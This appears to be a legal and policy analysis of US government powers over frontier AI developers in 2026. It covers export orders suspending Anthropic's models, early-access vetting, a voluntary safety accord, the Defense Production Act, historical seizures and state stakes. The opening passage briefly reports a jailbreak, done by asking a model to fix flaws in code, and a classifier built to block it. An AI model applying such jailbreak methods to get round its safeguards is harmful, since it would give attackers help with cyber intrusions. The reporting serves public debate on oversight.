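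Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak technique, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company conceded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but argued that a ban based on a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, stop nearly all new releases.

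The two sides then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed offline, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

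Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes what Anthropic committed to in return. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases. It also offered officials access to frontier models before release and computing power for joint research. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

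### Did the evidence justify the order?

The government had a serious danger to consider. An earlier version of Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. If a hostile intelligence service had used Fable 5 to find such flaws for a week, the government could not have undone the damage by banning the model afterwards. Mayer Brown, which doubts much of the legal reasoning, accepts that public information about the models gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

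The evidence about this particular jailbreak is weaker. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce Amazon's results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If this is right, a Chinese agency gained little from Fable 5 that it could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic tested only what Amazon had demonstrated. Officials also had to consider what else a jailbreak might unlock, and the British results gave them some reason for concern.

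Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. The department has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found something worse than Amazon did.

Amazon's reported role also shows that a government may learn about a model's faults from another company. The Cairo Review predicts that cloud companies will become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI because they host the models and can see problems early. These companies may have commercial reasons for what they report or leave out, which makes independent government testing more valuable.

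Anthropic says that groups including the US government tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. Because officials did not have to approve or reject the model after these tests, a dispute that might have delayed the launch instead led to a recall.

### Why Anthropic complied this time

Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand in February but obeyed Lutnick within hours in June. The difference follows from the obedience formula. In February, the company could legally reject a contract term. Refusing in June would have exposed it to prosecution, with no time to ask a court for protection.

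Anthropic also had less to gain from refusing. The Pentagon wanted it to give up two limits that the company considered matters of principle. The Commerce Department wanted better safeguards and closer cooperation on testing, and Anthropic already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The order therefore produced quick concessions, but it is poor evidence that the same threat would make a developer abandon a position it cared about more.

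### The June executive order

Trump had signed an executive order on early access on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
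3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model before the public does.

The 30 days come before release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made vetting compulsory, and that a later one set the period at 90 days.

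OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the Commerce Department's centre on voluntary testing, and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with it, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The executive order gave the main decision to the NSA instead. The agency has the expertise, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds unknown flaws.

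The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and presented it to leading companies at the White House, but decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) compiled its reported contents. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither phrase was clearly defined. Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, they keep the model in a high-security environment and limit their own employees' access to it. The access limit matters because companies often use new models internally long before they sell them.

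Publishing the test itself would show adversaries which skills the government fears, so keeping it secret makes sense, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the standards and requirements. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it because legislators are writing their own rules for frontier AI.

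### OpenAI's list of approved customers

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first big test of the voluntary route. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI released it only to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the group had around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI had not expected such severe limits.

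OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that the company limited the release at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Altman was blunter. He did not object to thorough safety testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports.

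It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. OpenAI had started consulting the administration before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI accepted the customer list, and its executives must have known what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler later made the connection himself when asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

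Choosing a model's first customers gives the government more influence than testing the model, which can delay a launch for everyone. Officials who choose the customers can decide which bank or software company gets a powerful tool before its competitors, and they could leave out a firm for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of this when Trump signed the order, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry reasonable. No evidence has emerged that officials chose GPT-5.6's first customers for political reasons, but OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check.

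### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Under the accord of 29 September, the government commits to less and the companies to more. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The cloud companies Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

The accord is 308 words long, and the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its provisions. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

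Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories meet to agree on standards. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government auditor or a common method of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' meetings may create antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

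On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
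| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

By the first deadline, a company must have hired an auditor but need not have passed an audit. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. The published provisions contain no fine, no loss of contracts and no power to stop a release, only a statement that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the president's AI task force, can still act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements. A firm that announced an audit and never held one would run some legal risk, but neither remedy would keep a dangerous model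 off the market. Anthropic's June commitments are stricter in this respect, because Lutnick's letter specifies the penalty for breaking them.

The accord gives the state very little control, since the companies choose the auditors and write the standards. Trump called it "almost a constitution", but David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, described it more accurately in AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* as "no substitute for hard law". It could still improve safety if auditors find faults and companies fix them. The president's task force plans a system for developers to notify the government of hacks and jailbreaks, but its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

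### Binding orders and voluntary agreements compared

| | Is-informed letter | Early access for the government | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Up to 30 days for the review | Three months to hire an auditor |
| Evidence | Officials must find an unacceptable risk but need not publish it | Classified test of cyber skills | Findings of an auditor the company hires |
| Right of appeal | None in the letter; a lawsuit is possible | No published procedure, but a company may decline to take part | Not needed, since the accord imposes no penalty |
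| Main side effect | Lawful users lose the model | Officials influence who gets it first | Companies set their own standards |

Speed is the best argument for the letter. If attackers are using a released model to break into hospitals, a government cannot wait a month for a review. Early access works better for an unreleased model, because delaying its release disrupts nobody's existing work.

The letter's weakness is that officials need so little evidence to use it. They could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people without showing its maker a written analysis. They could reduce this problem without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish a temporary control naming the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then test its models against the same threshold, and officials would find it harder to single out one developer.

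Challenging the department's decisions in court is possible but difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June on the ground that officials had exceeded their powers. Lutnick withdrew the order soon afterwards, which allowed the government to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. A short-lived order can therefore have most of its effect before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

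A company can legally refuse to give the government early access to a model, but that freedom is weaker while officials can respond with an is-informed letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". That slightly overstates it, because a developer can still release a model without permission, and officials would have to justify a ban under export law, however loosely. An actual licensing law might protect developers better, since legislators could include published criteria, deadlines and a right to a hearing.

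Such an order has side effects far beyond the company that receives it. In June, American customers lost a service because some other users were foreign, and allied governments began to doubt that they could rely on American models. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* reports warnings from investors that the freeze gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up. An order like Lutnick's would do little to restrict those models once people had downloaded the weights. The August framework reportedly excludes open models.

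## Compelling production and seizing firms

The US government can use an export order to keep a model off the market, but its main tool for making a developer supply one is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed the Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It originally had seven titles, but Congress let four lapse in 1953, including one that allowed the president to requisition property. The remaining three deal with orders, money and information.

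### What the Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a firm to fill a government order before its other orders. Agencies do this routinely in defence purchasing, including for software. The president can also make a firm accept a contract it would rather refuse, a power Trump used in March 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators. A third power, allocation, lets the president ration goods, services and facilities among users and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. According to James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026), the government has otherwise hardly used allocation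 since the Korean War.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Title III of the Defense Production Act allows loans, purchases and subsidies that expand the supply of things the military needs. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, most of it for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly. Biden used Title III for munitions and clean energy, and Trump has used it for minerals and fossil fuels. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million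 for 13 coal-fired power plants, with several announcements made alongside Republican candidates shortly before the midterm elections. This record supports the complaint in Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. Title III gives the government little command over an AI developer, though, because a firm can turn down a subsidy.

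Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies. Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of powerful models to report on their training, their model weights and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. In January 2024, the administration was preparing to enforce this requirement (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump rescinded the order a year later. Officials would have learned what a model could do without gaining any say over its release or use, but some Republicans still called the requirement an overreach.

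The same title covers voluntary agreements, which let competitors cooperate on defence needs with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The provision might also suit the signatories of the September AI accord, since lawyers have warned that the companies' meetings carry an antitrust risk.

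### One model, three demands

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act at a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026. Officials said they might declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to obtain its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that its reach depends on what exactly the government orders.

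Suppose Anthropic can process 10 million requests a day and has sold all of that capacity. The Pentagon first orders 2 million requests a day of the standard service, on standard terms, with priority over other customers. Anthropic would have to comply and make the others wait. This is the best-established use of Title I, and the company would have no good argument against it. Anthropic would also keep its two limits, because the Pentagon would be buying the same service as before.

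The Pentagon could then order the same model without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its lawyers would argue that the product is unchanged because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms of sale differ. They could add that the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses must include the power to set those terms. Anthropic would reply that its limits are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude. On that view, the government would be demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow.

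Under a Commerce Department regulation, a firm may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or perform the service, or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, so the government could take this defence away from the company before placing the order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein gave the government a slight advantage because the allocation power is so broad.

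The California court later found that the two limits existed only in the contract. That finding helped Anthropic answer the charge that it might sabotage its own product, but it would have strengthened the government's position if Anthropic had contested a DPA order, because it suggested that an unrestricted Claude was the same product under a different contract.

In the final scenario, the Pentagon orders Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses certain military tasks. Anthropic has a much stronger argument here, because its engineers would have to make something that does not yet exist. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. It could also cite agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which have long held that they can order goods a firm does not normally make. The ventilator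 order is a weak precedent, because General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators and did not fight the order in court.

Baker argues that if Congress had wanted to force firms to make unfamiliar products, it should have said so clearly. His argument is supported by the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. The Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It weakens the government's case less here, because Congress plainly intended the Defense Production Act to let presidents give orders to industry. It remains uncertain whether those orders can dictate a product's design.

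Even a lawful order to retrain a model might not produce the one the Pentagon wanted. If the new model was disappointing, officials would struggle to tell whether the technical problem was hard or the engineers had not tried very hard. With an order for trucks, they can count how many leave the factory. An order for the existing model also avoids this difficulty.

### Apple's phones and the First Amendment

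The closest legal comparison for forced retraining comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused, finding that the government was asking the court for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant.

The comparison is limited because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies. The Brooklyn phone also ran older software that Apple already knew how to bypass. The dispute over writing new code concerned a different phone, which had belonged to one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. In that case, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to help, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. The Apple cases suggest that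 judges may read a vague law narrowly when the government wants to force a technology company to help, but they do not settle whether the government can make a company build a product.

Retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are like an editor's choices about what to print, an order to change them would force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about how to select and rank online content are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this protection extends. Anthropic's argument would be stronger for a public chatbot than for a classified model that ranks targets, whose output looks more like a mechanical function than a message to the public. A priority order doesn't raise this issue. Removing the contractual limits raises it less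 than retraining does, because the model's answers stay the same.

### A threat without a court case

A company that thinks a Defense Production Act order is unlawful would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it, because refusing outright would risk prosecution. A judge can rule on that request within days, but until then the government would have the company's model, and the company could not be sure of winning. An official may therefore get a concession by mentioning the Act, without having to defend a legal theory. Baker observes that merely having a possible power available is sometimes enough.

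The threat did not make Anthropic comply. Amodei refused two days after the meeting, and the Pentagon never invoked the Act, as Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports. Hegseth excluded the company instead. Uncertainty may have constrained him too, because an order would have let Anthropic seek a ruling that could weaken the threat against every other developer.

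A second episode, in November, is harder to judge. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he had resigned. The *Washington Post*, citing three anonymous sources, reported that Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the company's board. The Pentagon said these discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Act does not let a president choose a private company's managers, but an administration official told the *Post* that the government could use it to force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work. Bill Greenwalt, a DPA expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said the law did not support such a use (The Daily Beast, *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete’s Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO*). It is also unclear whether Nvidia knew of the idea. If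 it did not, the idea could not have influenced the board's decision. Trump says he persuaded the directors himself.

Rozenshtein found it difficult to reconcile Hegseth's two threats against Anthropic. A DPA order implies that the military needs Claude so badly that the government must compel its supply, whereas a supply-chain designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep. Officials could defend both beliefs, since a military that depends on one supplier may need its product now and still regard that dependence as a danger. The Pentagon did go on using Claude for months while it looked for replacements. But one remedy would force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude and the other would remove it, so a judge reviewing either could ask why officials had seriously considered the other. Using them as alternative punishments for the same refusal made it look as though the Pentagon cared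 more about winning the argument than about its need for Claude or the risk of keeping it.

### Whether the Act is still in force

The DPA was still in force on 5 December 2026. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended them for short periods. The latest extension is in a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The bill's text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the DPA's expiry from 30 September to 11 December.

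Government funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that legislators expect another stopgap, lasting until February or March. It may also extend the DPA, as the last one did. If it does not, the president will lose the Title I powers until Congress acts. Voluntary agreements would survive, because *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists them among the four provisions that do not expire.

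Congress has not amended the Act to deal with AI. In March 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed barring agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the proposal 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

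In April the same committee unanimously approved a broader bill, H.R. 7688, which would renew the Act until September 2031. It mentions AI only as one of the fields a new subcommittee on emerging technology would consider. More important for developers, it would let a president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000, still a trivial sum for a frontier developer. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. Supporters of the Title I change also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill through a June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026).

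In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA against American companies would shatter its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The unanimous vote is some evidence against that warning, but it followed only a threat to use the DPA, and nobody knows whether the support would survive an actual order. Trump said in September that existing laws, including the DPA, were enough to control dangerous AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that experts replied that the government had never tested such laws on frontier models.

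### Seizures in two world wars

Seizure goes further than an order because the government takes possession of the business and runs it. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson used a 1916 law to take over most US railways, which wartime traffic had brought close to a standstill. The owners kept their property, and Congress set a rent for each railway based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ran the railways as a single network, relying heavily on experienced railwaymen. The government returned them in March 1920, having lost more than $1 billion on them.

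During the Second World War, a 1940 law let the government place compulsory orders with any firm that usually made the goods or was capable of making them, and take over the plant of a firm that refused. This wording supports Baker's reading of the DPA because it shows that Congress knew how to cover products a company did not already make. A similar 1948 provision, still in the US Code, covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces. A court would have to decide whether those words, written with factories and mines in mind, include an AI model.

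Most wartime seizures dealt with strikes. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, President Franklin Roosevelt sent troops to reopen a North American Aviation plant in California that a strike had closed. Congress passed a law specifically for such cases in 1943. In April 1944, the government seized premises of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer whose chairman had defied a government labour board, and soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government took over more of the company's premises that December. A trial judge ruled that the 1943 law, which covered production plants, did not apply to a retailer. An appeals court disagreed, and the government handed the business back before the Supreme Court could decide.

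These cases are an imperfect guide to AI. Roosevelt wanted factories to keep making what they already made, and the owners seldom objected to how the army would use the products. A government that seized a developer to remove its limits on using its models for surveillance or weapons would be doing something new.

### Truman and the steel mills

The leading case on seizure began in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman argued that soldiers needed the steel and that the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The workers then struck for more than seven weeks.

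Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president needed authority from either Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. The DPA then still contained its requisition title, but Truman had not used it. The government's lawyers said the title's procedure was too slow for the crisis.

Courts today rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

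1. The president acts with Congress's authorisation, and his power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the result may depend on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress, and his power is at its weakest.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set out other ways to deal with such disputes and, in 1947, had considered and rejected a general seizure power. As Roosevelt's attorney general, he had defended the 1941 seizure of the aircraft plant, so he had to explain why that case was different.

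A priority order for the ordinary Claude service would fall in the first category. An order to retrain Claude might start there too, but if a court decided that Title I did not cover it, the government would have to rely on the second. Seizing a whole developer without a statute would be close to what Truman did. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress let the DPA's requisition title expire but never prohibited seizure. The company could answer that Congress took the power away and left a narrower 1948 law, whose conditions the president must meet. The company seems to have the better argument, at least outside a sudden emergency when Congress had no time to act.

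### Paying for a developer

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful, and the Supreme Court has applied this rule to temporary wartime control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Court made the government pay $2,241.26 for losses it had caused at a mine in 1943, even though the company's own managers had kept running the mine. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court held that the army owed a laundry compensation for the customers it lost during the occupation, as well as for the use of its building and machines.

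The second ruling would matter greatly to an AI developer, because much of its value lies in things other than buildings and machines. Anthropic's reported value before its share sale exceeded the record $1.5 trillion defence budget that the administration was seeking, so Congress would have to appropriate an enormous sum for a permanent seizure. A temporary seizure would cost less, but the railway formula would not work for a developer with no history of profits, and the courts might spend years deciding on a fair rent. Title I is far cheaper, because the government pays only for the service it orders.

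### If the researchers resign

When the US government took over the railways in 1917, William McAdoo, who ran them, could rely on the workers to stay. They did the same jobs for better pay, and the government also controlled almost every other large railway they might have moved to. A researcher at a seized AI developer could join a rival or move abroad. The government could stop her from taking the model weights, but it could not make her keep working. Even the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant, left each worker free to quit.

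| What the government seizes | If few researchers leave | If most researchers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of current models | Work as before | Work as before, but fall behind newer models |
| Training code and data | Can produce the next model | Hard for newcomers to use well |
| Computers the firm owns | Useful | Useful to the government for other work |
| Computers the firm rents | Depend on the cloud company | Depend on the cloud company |
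| Customers | Mostly stay | Leave as better models appear elsewhere |

A government that takes over an AI developer could lose money if employees resign. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is worth $2 trillion, with $600 billion reflecting its current models, customers and equipment, and $1.4 trillion reflecting the models investors expect it to build. The government pays the full market price. If resignations then halve the value of the future models, the business is worth $1.3 trillion and the government has lost $700 billion. Taxpayers bear that loss because the shareholders have already been paid.

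How many employees would leave a seized company probably depends on the reason for the seizure. The engineers who resigned in 2026 over military contracts would be unlikely to work for a government that had taken their company to remove its limits on weapons. They might react differently if the state intervened to stop a dangerous training run, since many employees had asked for tools to slow AI development. Automated research would also reduce the damage from departures.

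Resignations matter least when the government seizes a data centre to shut down a model or keep its weights from a foreign buyer, because officials then need only guards and a few competent engineers. They need most of the people who built the model if they want a better one next year.

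## State ownership and state-run AI development

A government that wants a say in a company can buy shares instead of seizing the business. Its influence depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on their number. The Trump administration's large holding in the chipmaker Intel gives it almost no control, while a single share in US Steel lets the president veto some of the company's main decisions.

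### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel in return for 9.9% of the company, which made the government Intel's largest single shareholder. It had already promised Intel this money as support but had not yet paid it. In its filing, Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The shares would not help the Pentagon get Intel to make a particular chip.

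Trump's influence over Intel came from the presidency. Days before the deal, he called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* recounts that he then suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed. Trump also lobbied for Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang in November 2026, although the government owned no part of Nvidia.

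A golden share is a small or nominal shareholding that carries special rights. Chinese state bodies hold them in some technology companies, and the US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president block decisions such as moving production abroad or closing certain plants early. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its rights.

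A golden share in an AI developer could let officials veto a sale to a foreign buyer or the publication of model weights. It would be much less useful for making the developer do something new, because a veto can only prevent changes. A veto over changes to Anthropic's usage policy, for example, would have protected the two limits that the Pentagon wanted to remove.

A majority of the voting shares would normally let the government choose the directors, who could then rewrite the policy. The administration has tried to get a majority stake in a battery company. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*, a critical account of a Reuters report, describes how the Commerce Department sought 51% of Pure Lithium in July 2026. Lutnick reportedly told the company that the government needed control so that the Pentagon and other agencies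 could use its batteries. Pure Lithium offered 9.9%, and the talks failed. A frontier AI developer could also refuse, and a majority stake in one would cost far more. At the value of nearly $2 trillion reported before Anthropic's share sale, 51% of the company would have cost about $1 trillion.

### The proposal for a public stake in AI developers

Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed a public stake with White House officials for more than a year before the idea became public in June 2026. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, under his plan, OpenAI would donate stock to a fund that let Americans share in the industry's profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in stock, whereas supporters in the industry talked of stakes of 1 to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump liked the general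 idea of a public stake and said that the public could become "a partner with the companies".

In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* reports that Altman also suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

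At an OpenAI valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would receive about $5. The stake would also bring little control. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, the government would have only 5% of them, and under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints the directors. The government could not use such a stake to rewrite the usage policy or see training plans unless it negotiated those rights separately. Sanders's 50% stake could give it real control, depending on the voting rights attached to the stock.

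A small stake might change the government's behaviour more than the company's. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and was considering a safety order that would reduce the company's value by 10%. The order would cost the government about $4.3 billion on paper. The loss would be small relative to the federal budget, but a president might not want to explain it.

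The government's stake in Intel rose in value to as much as $61 billion and then fell within weeks to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump cited the Intel profit when *Time* asked him about stakes in AI developers, so he evidently pays attention to these figures.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government was becoming a referee with a stake in the teams. Altman's proposal would partly answer this objection, because officials would have less reason to favour one leading developer if the government held the same share of each. But they would still have a reason to protect those developers from new competitors and costly rules.

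Some administration officials dislike the idea of state ownership. Asked in September whether the government should own part of the AI companies, Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, replied "I hope not", BOL News reports. He did not want the government involved in running them, though he also warned against leaving too much power with a few AI executives. His answer suggests that an official can want strict control over military use without wanting ownership. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposed a stake in Nvidia, saying the company did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

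The government's legal authority to take stakes is also uncertain. The administration has often justified them by citing the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking, but the Cato Institute points out that the Act does not expressly let the Commerce Department take stock. Officials had grants to Intel that they could convert into shares, but they have given Nvidia no equivalent funding, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes. An AI developer without such grants would present the same problem. Donated shares would avoid this problem, but a company that needs the government's goodwill to release its models may not feel free to refuse, or may expect favours in return.

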